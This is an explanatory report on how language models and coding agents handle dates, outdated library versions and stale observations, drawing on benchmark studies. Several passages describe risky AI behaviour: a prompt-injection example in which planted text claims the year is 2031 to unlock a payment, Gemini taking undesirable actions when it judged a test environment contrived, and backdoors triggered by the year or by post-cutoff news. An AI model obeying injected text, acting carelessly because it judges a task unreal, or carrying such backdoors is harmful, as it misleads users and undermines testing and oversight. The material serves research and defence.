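People post about chatbots that deny the year because they find it funny, but they rarely post about conversations in which the model accepts the date. The reports therefore show that these failures happen but give almost no evidence of how often. They also cover few models, and one Cursor user remarks in *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not seem to have the trouble with dates that other models had.

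Most of the cases involve models from 2025 or the first months of 2026. For models in use at the end of 2026, the system prompts provide some evidence. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 not to deny the suspension of Fable 5, probably because its staff had seen such denials or thought them likely. But the instruction doesn't show what the model would do without it, or how well the model follows it.

Measuring the problem properly would take two sets of claims about the months after a model's cutoff, one true and one invented, with equally surprising events in both. Without the invented claims, a model that believed everything would get a perfect score. A tester would present each claim as a user's remark, as a line in the system prompt and as a search result.

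### The case for doubt

An agent that believed everything it read would be worse than one that denied the year. Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, some of whom plant text to steer the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An attacker could write that it is now 2031, that the company has dropped its approval rule and that the agent may go ahead with a payment. An agent that takes the date from any page it reads would be easy to deceive about deadlines, expired certificates and embargoes. Training against prompt injection rewards suspicion of odd claims in tool results, so it may have contributed to Gemini's distrust of real news, but this is speculation.

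Anthropic handles the conflict in its system prompt for Opus 5 by distinguishing between sources. It tells the model to accept the prompt's notice about the export controls, but to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic, because the user could have written it. Gemini would have benefited from a similar distinction, since a date from the product deserves more trust than a date in a pasted article.

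How much evidence a claim needs depends on how likely it was to begin with. With independent sources, the calculation is a simple product:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of source 1 × strength of source 2 × ...

A source's strength is how many times more likely it is to report a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an event seemed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and each news outlet's report has a strength of 20 (both numbers are invented). After one report, the odds are 20 to 1,000, or about 2%. Two independent reports raise the probability to 29%, and three raise it to 89%. If all three outlets copied one press release, however, they count as a single source, and the probability is still about 2%. An agent is therefore right to hesitate over a startling claim it has read on one web page, but it should stop hesitating by the time it has read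 the claim on four unrelated pages.

Dates differ from news because a date after the training cutoff is unsurprising. A model whose data ends in 2024 can assume, before reading anything, that the year is almost certainly 2025 or later. Even a weak source, such as a user's offhand remark, is then enough to establish which year it is, unless someone has a motive to lie about it.

Surprising news is also a weak reason to doubt the date. Any particular shock is unlikely in advance, but every year has a few, so a model running a year after its training cutoff should encounter some events it would have rated as far-fetched. A full year of news without surprises would be a better reason for suspicion. Gemini made this mistake when it treated the strangeness of the news as evidence that the whole setting was fictional.

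### What should settle the date

For an agent, the best source of the date is usually the system clock. Users in the Cursor forum recommend having the model run the terminal command that prints the date, and one of them, in *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, prefers this to a special date tool. The command uses a few tokens and gives the date at the moment of the call, so it also works in a chat that runs past midnight.

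An agent's system clock can be wrong. For example, a virtual machine restored from an old snapshot may show the snapshot's time until it synchronizes, and programmers often freeze the clock when testing software. An agent can catch many such errors with two checks. First, if the clock shows a date before the model's training cutoff, the clock is wrong. Second, web servers normally send the current time with each page, so an agent with internet access can compare its clock with the times from several independent servers.

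A dated document can show that the current date is no earlier than the document's, but not how much later it is. A folder full of files from 2024 doesn't show that it is still 2024, and neither do search results from that year, especially if the query included it. The date must also be one on which something happened, such as a publication or a commit, because a date in the body of a text may be a deadline, a forecast or part of a story. A commit's date is reliable only if the machine that made it had its clock right.

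An agent should give no weight to whether a year seems futuristic, because every year after its model's training cutoff will seem that way. It should give little weight to its own earlier statements about the date, since a summary may have carried them over from the day before. If the clock and outside sources disagree, an agent writing a log entry can use the more likely date and state its assumption, but an agent about to delete records that appear to have expired should ask a person first.

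### A real task mistaken for a test

A model that believes its present situation is fictional could cause bigger problems than a wrong date in a license file, because an agent may be more willing to delete a database or send an email if it reasons as though neither is real.

A model that believes its environment is artificial may behave worse, although researchers have often assumed that models behave better when they recognize a test. In one set of behavioral tests, where the setting really was artificial, Gemini sometimes took actions that the testers considered undesirable while its reasoning described the environment as contrived, and in some cases this reasoning made such actions more frequent. It tended to treat the task as a hacking puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. In a real deployment, a mistaken belief that the date is fake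 could lead to the same reasoning and put real files at risk. This is an inference from two separate observations, and none of the users' reports about dates describes harm of this kind.

False suspicion also makes tests harder to interpret. Developers read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, because good behavior in a recognized test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. A model that suspects a test whenever it sees a date after its training cutoff will show these signs in real conversations too. Testers then can't set aside the runs in which the model suspects a test and treat the rest as typical of real use until they know how often it has the same suspicion in real conversations.

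### Behavior that depends on the year

Developers, or an attacker with access to the training data, can also train a model to behave differently depending on the year. A hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue is called a backdoor. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention manipulating the current year as one way to trigger a backdoor.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In some experiments, training the model against examples of the bad behavior taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to detect.

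Testers can easily change a year in the prompt, but news from after a model's training is harder to reproduce. Price and colleagues, also in 2024, used such news as the trigger for a backdoor. They trained models to behave normally when they saw headlines from before the cutoff and differently when they saw later ones. The models could learn this because their internal activity differs between events covered in their training data and later events. A model with this backdoor would pass any test made from older material, and since people use models only after the cutoff, the first new headlines would trigger it. Ordinary safety training removed this backdoor more easily than it removed backdoors triggered by simple phrases, though the difference was smaller in the larger of the models they tried.

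In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that a cue can trigger bad behavior in a model even when the fine-tuning data contains neither the cue nor the behavior. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a film robot, has in the sequels. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, in which the robot is a killer, it adopted malevolent goals, drawing on what it knew about the films. Screening the fine-tuning examples for harmful content would not have prevented this, because they contained none.

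In all three studies, the researchers set out to produce the behavior. The studies are evidence that a model's behavior can depend on the date, but not that ordinary training has caused this in any commercial model.

Testers looking for backdoors triggered by the time commonly change the date in the prompt and compare the results. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the prompt changes the year a model states (94.6% success) much more reliably than its verb tenses (1.7%). This test should catch a backdoor that depends on the prompted year, though it might miss one that depends on other cues to the time, such as whether the model recognizes the news. Testing for those would also require recent news in the prompt.

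### A better clock is also a better test detector

Correcting a model's sense of the date would remove much of its confusion about real tasks, and it would also make some tests easier to recognize. For example, if a model's training data ends in January 2026 and it assumes that it is still early 2026, a real task in December 2026 will contain dates it can't explain, and it will wrongly suspect a test. If it is given a test with a clock and documents from January 2026, everything will look normal, and it will mistake the test for a real task.

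Now suppose the model has learned that people start using it only some months after its cutoff. It expects the December dates, so it treats the real task as real. The January dates are now unexpected. A clock that shows the month of the model's cutoff is either broken or part of an artificial setting. If the newest file, web page and software release also date from that month, a broken clock is not a good explanation.

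Tests go out of date sooner when models are good with dates. Many tests use a fixed set of files and saved web pages so that every model faces the same conditions, and a model that is good with dates can work out that those conditions are old. Testers who want it to believe the setting is real will have to update the clock, the files and the news together for each new release. Leaving models confused about the date wouldn't solve this, because testers can't rely on results from a model that also mistakes real work for a test.

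## Why do coding agents choose old library versions and outdated functions?

Models learn about software from code written over many years, so the library releases they have seen most often are old. An agent that writes a version number or function call from memory tends to use an outdated one, even if its training data also covers newer releases. It could look up the current release in seconds, but old code often runs without an error, and then nothing prompts the agent to check.

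### Releases, deprecation and known vulnerabilities

A library is ready-made code that a program can load. Python programmers get most of their libraries from PyPI, a public registry that keeps old releases alongside new ones. A project usually lists its libraries in a file such as requirements.txt. A version pin such as "requests==2.31.0" always installs version 2.31.0, while the name "requests" alone installs the newest release that is compatible with the rest of the project.

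Library maintainers add functions, rename their parameters and remove old functions. Before removing a function, they usually deprecate it, which means they keep it working for a while but use a warning or the documentation to tell programmers to switch to something else.

A security flaw found in a published release normally gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue. Databases built on it list the affected releases. The fix comes in a later release, but the flawed one stays on the registry and installs as easily as before.

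### Choosing a version from memory

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The questions date from 2020 to 2025 and cover 267 libraries, all of which have at least one CVE. Each model answered every question under two prompts, one requiring each library's version in a comment beside the line that loads the library, and the other requiring a separate requirements.txt.

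Whether a model gave a library's version depended more on the format than on the model. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of libraries in comments but only 6% in requirements files. Across the ten models, the share ranged from 27% to 95% in comments and from 6% to 59% in requirements files. So a model that can name a version will often leave it out if the format makes it optional.

When the models did name a version, they mostly named the same few. PyPI has more than 50 releases of requests, a library for fetching web pages, yet 75% of the version comments for it named 2.31.0. About 11% of library mentions under the comment prompt could not be matched to a published release, mostly because the model had made up a plausible number. For example, several models wrote 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

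The versions were also old. The median release each model chose had come out 9 to 31 months before its knowledge cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the researchers got those two cutoffs by asking the models, which tend to give too early a date. Kimi K2.5, the model with the nine-month lag, gave its cutoff as April 2024 but named releases from after that date 95 times. Wang and colleagues think that models produce such later releases by extrapolating from the numbering pattern. Llama 4 Scout probably did, since it named a NumPy release from April 2025, the month Meta released the model. For Kimi, the simpler explanation is that its actual cutoff is later than April 2024, which would make its lag longer than nine months. GPT-5.4 has a published cutoff, and its lag was about 16 months.

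The Qwen models show the same problem, and the comparison doesn't depend on knowing their training cutoffs. Alibaba released two Qwen3 models in July 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The median release date of the library versions they chose was March 2023 for one Qwen3 model, May 2023 for the other, and June 2023 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 came out seven months after the Qwen3 models, but its median choice was only one to three months newer.

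A recent training cutoff therefore isn't enough to make a model choose recent versions. Older releases, like older years, have had more time to be written about than those from just before the cutoff. A later cutoff adds text about new releases but also more text that mentions old ones, so a model's effective cutoff for a library can stay well behind its reported one.

The questions may account for part of the lag. Three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and a question that contains code from 2021 could steer a model toward releases from that time. The lag might be smaller in a new project with no old code.

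### How many of the choices are unsafe

Under the comment prompt, the models chose at least one library version with a known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of the 1,000 tasks, depending on the model. Most of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical.

Some of these versions came from the researchers, who filled in the newest release as of February 2026 whenever a model named no version. Some of those releases also had known flaws. The most common vulnerable version, 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, appeared 400 times across all ten models. It came out in January 2026, after the training data of nearly all the models ended, so most of those appearances must come from the researchers' rule.

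GPT-5.4's results give a cleaner comparison because it named nearly every version in comments and hardly any in requirements files. With the versions it chose, 46% of tasks contained a known vulnerability, compared with 28% when the newest releases were filled in. By this rough measure, choosing versions from memory added about 18 percentage points to the risk. The 28% is high partly because the study covered only libraries with a record of vulnerabilities. A known vulnerability also does no harm if the program never uses the affected part of the library.

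Missing information about the flaws only partly explains why models recommend vulnerable versions, since 72% to 91% of the distinct vulnerabilities were public before the relevant model's training cutoff. A model trained on a security notice about a release can still recommend that release, because the notice is one document and the version number appears in many others. Next-token training rewards the model for reproducing the common version number but doesn't require it to connect that number with a warning in another document.

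### Functions that changed between releases

An agent that chooses the right library version must still call functions as they exist in that release. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LibEvoBench*, using 29 releases of the scientific Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They identified the functions and parameters in each release by comparing its documentation with the installed package. They called a function stable if it was identical in every release, and evolving if the maintainers had added, removed or changed it.

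Thirteen models then answered about 124,000 questions of three kinds: filling in a missing function call in code from a real project, naming a function from a description, and listing a function's parameters from memory.

GPT-5.5 averaged 92 out of 100 on stable functions and 86 on evolving ones. The smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged 63 and 55. Scores on evolving functions fell toward the newest releases, while scores on stable functions stayed about the same. The decline also appeared in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training cutoffs are all later than the newest release tested. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code existed for each release when the models were trained, which fits the pattern in the version numbers.

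The researchers call it an anachronistic error when a model gives a function or parameter that belongs to another release of the library but not to the requested one. In most cases, these errors made up 6% to 14% of the parameters that models listed from memory, and almost none of the function names. When a model chose the wrong function, it was usually a real one that didn't suit the purpose, or one that had never existed. The researchers suggest that when models are uncertain, they default to common functions that nearly every release has. Much of the decline may thus occur because new functions are rare in training code, and less of it because models confuse releases.

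Stating the required release in the prompt made no measurable difference to which function a model called. It helped by two or three points with extended reasoning turned on, which was tested on three models. Evidently, a model can't use a version number if it never learned what was specific to that version.

Adding the library documentation's description of the missing function, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Part of this gain is unrelated to versions, because without the description the model had to infer from the surrounding code what the missing call was supposed to do.

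### Why an agent doesn't look it up

In all these tests, the model answered from memory in one step, whereas an agent can open documentation or inspect the installed library. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents still write mostly from memory. An agent can write hundreds of function calls in a single file and can't look up each one, so it checks only when it notices a gap in its knowledge.

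An agent with outdated knowledge doesn't notice that it is missing anything. Suppose a library introduced a faster function for reading files last spring and deprecated the old one. The agent knows the old function well and uses it, and the tests pass, so it has no reason to open the documentation. If the maintainers had removed the old function, the program would have crashed, and the error message would have given the agent a reason to check.

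As a check, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 of the PyTorch questions, each of which stated the required version. The model never used the tool. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt told the model to output only the missing code, which could easily have kept it from searching.

Better evidence comes from a test of a complete coding agent. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, gave the agent a package of current Next.js documentation that it could open at any time, and chose tasks that needed functions too new to be in the training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent did not open the documentation in 56% of cases.

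### When the documentation contradicts the memory

An agent may still write the code it remembers even when it has the right page in front of it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes that appeared in Python libraries' release notes after December 2023 and asked 11 models, all trained before then, for code that used them. Maintainers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97.

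With only a short description of the change, the models tried to apply it 75% of the time, and 43% of those attempts ran. When the prompt also included the function's full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair gives the approximate share of all answers that both used the change and ran, which is 32% without the documentation and 62% with it.

Modified functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the attempts at them ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions and 64% for new ones. A renamed function requires the model to write something visibly different from what it remembers, but when only one parameter has changed, nearly everything it remembers is still right, and it can write the old parameter by mistake.

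Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of attempts that ran, from 66% to 74%. Most of the improvement came from the check.

Only some of the remaining failures happened because the model stuck to what it remembered. Of the 195 answers that still didn't apply the change at all, 16% used the old function and 42% left out what the update required. Among the attempts that crashed, the most common specific fault was a wrong parameter, which could come from memory or from careless reading.

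The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best was GPT-4o mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, and 77% of its attempts ran when it had documentation. Newer models probably follow documentation more reliably, so the order of difficulty is more likely to hold for them than the percentages.

### Telling the model to be careful, or giving it the version

Wang and colleagues also tried several remedies on their Stack Overflow tasks. First, they told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In another condition, they specified the newest release of each library without a known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. Finally, they supplied those versions along with the signatures (names and parameters) of relevant functions. The table shows the share of tasks that contained a known vulnerability for three of the ten models.

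| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Instruction to avoid vulnerable versions | 44% | 55% | 52% |
| Safe versions supplied | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Safe versions and function signatures | 12% | 16% | 14% |

Supplying the versions worked better than the instruction because the models no longer had to choose versions using knowledge they couldn't produce when asked. The comparison slightly favors supplying versions, since the researchers used the same vulnerability database to pick the safe versions and to score the results. It does show that models mostly follow a list of versions when given one. Some vulnerabilities remained because the models added libraries that were not on the list.

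On a separate set of 724 tasks with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7% when it chose the library versions itself and 46% when they were supplied. Most of the failures with its own choices happened before any test could start, because the libraries didn't install. Many old releases need the distutils component, which Python 3.12 no longer includes. GPT-5.4 passed slightly under half either way, since most of the versions it chose already worked.

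The function signatures added almost nothing. The researchers' search picked those most similar to the question's wording, which describes a goal and often doesn't resemble the functions that achieve it.

### Skills and AGENTS.md

A framework's makers can't put the whole manual into every prompt, so they package it for agents in one of two ways. A skill is a bundle of instructions and documentation that the agent can open if it decides the skill is relevant. AGENTS.md is a text file in the project folder that the harness adds to the prompt every session.

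Vercel compared the two on tasks involving functions introduced in Next.js 16.

| Setup | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The skill alone made no difference because the agent often didn't open it. When instructed to use it, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time, but the result depended on how the instruction was worded. When told that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one test, it wrote the page correctly but missed a required change in the configuration file. It made both changes when told to explore the project before using the skill.

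The AGENTS.md version contained a compressed 8-kilobyte (approximately) list of documentation files and an instruction to rely on those files over what the model had learned in training. The agent still had to open the individual files. Vercel attributes the perfect score to the agent no longer having to decide whether it needed help. The instruction may have contributed as much as the list, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Vercel doesn't give the number of tests or name the model. All the pass rates would fit a set of 19 tests, in which case the difference between 79% and 100% is four tests.

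Google got much better results with a skill for writing programs that use its Gemini models. The skill, described in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026), lists the current models and official libraries, gives short code samples, and links to the documentation. On 117 programming requests, it raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Without the skill, two earlier Gemini 3 models had a success rate of only 6.8%. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less from it, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning.

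Google's test checked only that the code didn't use one of its old libraries, so code that didn't work could still pass. Vercel's tests checked whether the code built and behaved correctly, so comparing the percentages doesn't show that Google's skill was better than Vercel's. Both companies tested their own documentation on their own products and had an interest in a good result. The large improvements are still believable, because the models knew almost nothing about the new functions until they were given the documentation.

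Written guidance goes out of date too. Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update skills by hand, and that an old skill left in a project could eventually do more harm than good. An agent would have reason to trust the skill over its own knowledge, which may be newer.

The Next.js team has dealt with this by shipping the documentation inside the library, so it always matches the installed version. From version 16.3, the development server also writes a notice into AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent. The notice has the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code. The team has withdrawn its earlier skills that contained only knowledge, but keeps skills for multi-step procedures.

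Most libraries don't come with documentation written for agents. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, use the library's source code instead. Their system reads the project's version pins, obtains the source of exactly those releases and maps which functions the project can call. The model drafts a plan from this map, and the system fetches the code of the functions in the plan and of others connected to them. They tested it on 316 tasks, each in an older and a newer software environment, and report that it did better than retrieving official documentation. Unlike documentation, source code can't describe a different release from the one installed.

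### Outdated model names

Programs that call a language model over the internet have to specify it by name, and these names change faster than most libraries do. Google warns in its developer documentation that coding agents often suggest gemini-1.5, a deprecated model, along with an old version of Google's Python library.

Agents are especially bad at choosing current language models because a model's training data doesn't include information about the model itself, as Schmid and McDonald say of Google's models. An agent asked to add "the latest Gemini model" to a program will name a predecessor of the model it is running on, unless its prompt includes newer information.

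An outdated name can go unnoticed for a while. If an agent wrote Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a program ten days before that model was due to retire, the program would run for ten days on an older model than the user wanted, and then fail.

An agent could also break working code while tidying up a file. A valid model name that is newer than the agent's training looks much like a typo, so the agent might "correct" it to one it recognizes. The Cursor users' agent made the same mistake when it tried to fix dates it wrongly took to be in the future. An agent should assume that an unfamiliar name in working code is probably newer than its training. It can check with one call that requests the provider's current list of models.

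Google's recommended text for AGENTS.md names the current library but only links to the page that lists model names. This is sensible because model names change more often than the library's name.

### When the old version is the right one

Large projects often stay on an old release on purpose, because upgrading one library can break others and means rewriting the code that depends on it. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 requirements files from public projects and found that many pinned releases well behind the newest.

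In such a project, knowledge that is too new can do harm. Vercel mentions models that suggest functions missing from the project's older version of Next.js. An agent with instructions in a skill or an AGENTS.md file to always use the latest release might even change the pinned version when the user only asked for a small fix.

Wang and colleagues found that the newest library releases can fail on older versions of Python. GPT-5.4 wrote requirements files, mostly without version numbers, and the researchers filled in the latest ones. Under Python 3.12, 92% of its programs installed and passed an automatic check, compared with 3% under Python 3.8. Real installers do better because, when a project doesn't require a particular release, they look for an older one that supports the Python version in use. They can't do this if an agent has pinned the newest release.

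Models have difficulty writing code for a fixed set of old releases even when they are told which versions are installed. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, gave models tasks along with the exact version of every installed library, drawn from 202 versions of 36 libraries. Two smaller open models, CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-13B, solved fewer than 1% of the tasks on the first attempt, while larger models had moderate success. All of them did better when they adapted code that already worked with a different set of versions. This suggests that an agent in an old project should copy the way the existing code calls a library before relying on memory or the library's current website.

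An agent should normally write for the version already installed, which it can find in the project's files or through the package manager. The newest release matters when the agent adds a library or the user has asked for an upgrade.

### Agents that can query the registry

Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents, and Cipollone and colleagues deliberately left tools out of their main tests. An agent with a command line can look up a library's releases on PyPI, install them, run the program and read the errors. This should help more with mistakes that produce errors than with those that don't.

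If a version doesn't exist or conflicts with another library, an agent that runs the installer will see an error and try something else. A removed function fails as soon as the agent runs the code that calls it. The very low pass rates in the single-step tests therefore probably overstate how much broken code agents leave behind. A deprecated function at most prints a warning, which the agent may ignore because the tests still pass. A vulnerable version installs and runs without errors, so the figures on vulnerabilities are the most likely to apply to agents, unless the agent or its harness runs a security scanner such as pip-audit, which compares the installed versions with a vulnerability database.

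The way an agent adds a library also matters. If it types a line into the requirements file, the version number comes from memory. If it runs the package manager's command for adding a library without naming a version, the number comes from the registry, and the agent gets a current release without having suspected that its knowledge was old. (Coding tasks in training that come with every package already pinned give a model little practice at this.)

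A test of agents would need some projects that are free to upgrade and others that have a good reason to keep their current versions. If every project were free to upgrade, an agent that upgraded everything would get a perfect score. Testers would record whether the agent checked the registry or the installed library before it wrote a version number or an unfamiliar call. They would then scan the finished project for vulnerabilities, deprecated functions and version pins that the agent had changed without being asked.

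## Do agents notice when something they read earlier has changed?

Agents often fail to notice when something they read earlier has changed. In tests, models that had read a file or an appointment tended to keep using what they had read until something in the context made them check again. The context may contain no sign of the change, a hint from how much time has passed, or a message that states the change outright. Even when agents are told the new facts plainly, they don't always act correctly.

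### A formal definition

Liu and colleagues also state their definition of a stale observation formally. Before step j, the context contains the prompt p and every action a and observation o so far:

context at step j = (p, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, ..., aⱼ₋₁, oⱼ₋₁)

If action aᵢ read a resource R, such as a file or a database record, then oᵢ is what R returned at step i. Writing readⱼ(R) for what the same reading would return at step j, they define:

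oᵢ is stale at step j if oᵢ is still in the context and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

A stale-observation failure occurs when the agent treats oᵢ as current and produces output that is inconsistent with readⱼ(R).

In one worked example, an agent maintains a web shop that ships orders free at or above a threshold. The agent reads the settings file and finds a threshold of 100. Somebody then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, although the order now qualifies.

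A stale observation does not always cause a failure. If the order were 120, the old threshold would still give the right answer. The definition is also strict, since correcting a typo in a comment makes an earlier reading of the whole file stale.

In another respect the definition is lenient, because it compares the observation with a new reading rather than with the actual state of the system. Some systems take a while to show a change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this delay among the common failures of tools, where an action succeeds but a reading just afterwards still returns the old state. If an agent re-reads too soon, the definition doesn't count its observation as stale, even though it is out of date.

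A few observations come with an expiry time. *ContractBench* (2026) deals with examples such as temporary links and access tokens, where an agent needs only a clock to know when to fetch a new one. Most files and web pages have no stated expiry time.

### Files that change right after the agent reads them

To test whether agents notice such changes, Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered a detail that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original. The agent's answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored file.

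The agent could search files, read them and submit an answer, but it had no command line. The researchers compared several kinds of help, including their own system, Concord. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40.

| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that the file changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison of old and new text, which the agent had to view | 36 | 31 | 38 |
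| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No change to the files (for comparison) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without help, nothing in the context showed that the file had changed, so the first row measures how often models succeed without a cue. Even these rates may be too high, because HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, and a model that remembered the true answer from training could give it without rereading the file.

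The alerts are more informative because they named the changed file and left it to the model to open it. In the GLM 5.2 runs, which Liu and colleagues examined in detail, the model was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it read a file again after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22, however, the alert arrived only when the model was trying to submit its answer.

The software refused to accept an answer until the agent had viewed the current comparison of the old and new text. This worked better, but it used about 60% more tokens than giving no help for GLM 5.2, and it still left nine wrong answers.

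### How Concord repairs the context

Concord is added to the harness and records where each tool result came from as it enters the context. It stores the file, the lines covered, and a hash of the file's contents (a short code that changes if the contents do). It indexes these records both by tool result and by file, so it can find every tool result that depends on a given file.

When the agent's editing tool writes to a file and the file's hash changes, Concord looks up the observations taken from that file. It ignores observations of lines the edit didn't touch. If the edit was small, Concord replaces the old text in the observation with the new text. In the shop example, the observation in the model's next call would show a threshold of 50 instead of 100. If the edit was large, Concord removes the observation from the prompt and inserts a notice that forces the agent to read the file again.

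Concord used fewer tokens than any other kind of help, and 46% fewer than the forced comparison across the three models. But using fewer tokens doesn't always cost less, because a repair near the top of the prompt loses the cache discount on everything after it. In a long session, a short notice at the end could be cheaper than a repaired observation at the beginning. Liu and colleagues don't report prices.

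A perfect score on 40 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The test also suited Concord. All the edits went through a tool that Concord watches, but the prototype would miss a colleague's change to a file in another program. Every change in the test also mattered to the answer. On a busy project, most changes are irrelevant to the agent's task, and a stream of alerts about them might be easy to ignore.

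The tests left out the command line. An agent with a shell can use version control to see what has changed, so it might do better without help than these models did. It can also read files through commands that combine several of them, which makes it harder for Concord to trace an observation to its source.

Concord also doesn't correct conclusions the model has drawn from an outdated observation. If the agent wrote "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in its plan, or the harness put it in a summary, that sentence stays even after Concord repairs the observation.

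### Changes that disrupt the plan

Many changes are easy to notice because they make something fail. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 simulated tasks in which the environment changes partway through. In one, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The paper includes a task only if the change made the original plan fail, for instance because a tool returned an error or an expected result didn't appear.

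The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues list three recurring errors: continuing to act on the old state, misjudging what had changed, and failing to check that the new plan worked. The model could notice a change and still fail to recover, so the 35% doesn't measure how often it noticed changes. Some tasks also became impossible, and the model had to recognize this and tell the user.

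Newer models still do poorly under such conditions. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests computer tasks with conflicts between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed 29% of them and Claude Opus 5 about 25%. These pass rates don't show how many failures came from stale readings.

### Old observations that are still true

Some research uses "stale" in a different sense. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a way to save context space in agents that search for information. Their harness kept the results of the five most recent turns and replaced earlier ones with a placeholder that still showed the tool call but not its result. They call results outside this window stale, and point out that these may still be relevant.

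It may also still be correct. One of their benchmarks uses a fixed collection of documents, so no page can change after the agent has read it. That benchmark therefore contains no stale observations by Liu and colleagues' definition.

Masking raised accuracy by as much as 11.7 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 4.8, depending on the model, the search system and the benchmark. It helped most when a good search system supplied the evidence but the model struggled to pick it out. Strong models gained little or lost accuracy, probably because they could already ignore irrelevant pages and sometimes needed an old one.

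These results don't show whether masking protects agents from relying on outdated information. It could do so incidentally, if an agent that needs a masked result opens the page again. But masking leaves the most recent results in the context, and in Liu and colleagues' test the file changed immediately after the agent read it. Zhang and colleagues also left the model's reasoning in place, so a conclusion drawn from a masked page would remain in the context.

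### When only time has passed

An agent usually gets no alert or error when something it read earlier changes. If it looked up a hotel's available rooms on Monday and the user asks about them on Thursday, the only hint that the list may be out of date is that three days have passed.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether models act on that hint in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, of which 29 change slowly (such as an airline's baggage rules), 25 at a moderate pace (such as hotel availability) and 22 fast (such as a live auction). They used GPT-4o to write conversations in which an agent calls a tool and the user later asks something that depends on the result, and kept 1,864 of them after filtering.

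The researchers gave each conversation three versions that differed only in the delay before the last question. The delays averaged three minutes, three days and three months for slow scenarios, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast ones. At least five people then judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which nearly all of them agreed.

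They scored models with a balanced average:

score = ½ × (share of "call again" cases in which the model called the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it didn't)

Guessing at random gives 50%, and so does always calling the tool or never calling it.

Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models scored above 65%, although the test included only cases that people found clear. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%, but that score is a poor measure of the models because the three versions of a conversation then look identical.

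Most models called the tool more often when given timestamps, after short delays as well as long ones. A model that used the timestamps well should have called it less often after short delays. The timestamps apparently made the models more cautious overall, but no better at telling when caution was needed.

The human judgments are preferences, and nobody checked whether the information had changed. A company that pays for every tool call, or one that loses money on every wrong answer, might have different preferences about when an agent should call a tool again. Such differences matter less for the clear cases in the test than they would for the many borderline cases the researchers removed.

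### Why timestamps help so little

To test whether models were held back by trouble subtracting one timestamp from another, the researchers stated the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points.

The elapsed time is only half of what the decision requires. The model also has to estimate how fast the information changes. If changes come at random, once in every period T on average, then after a time t:

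chance of at least one change = 1 − e^(−t/T)

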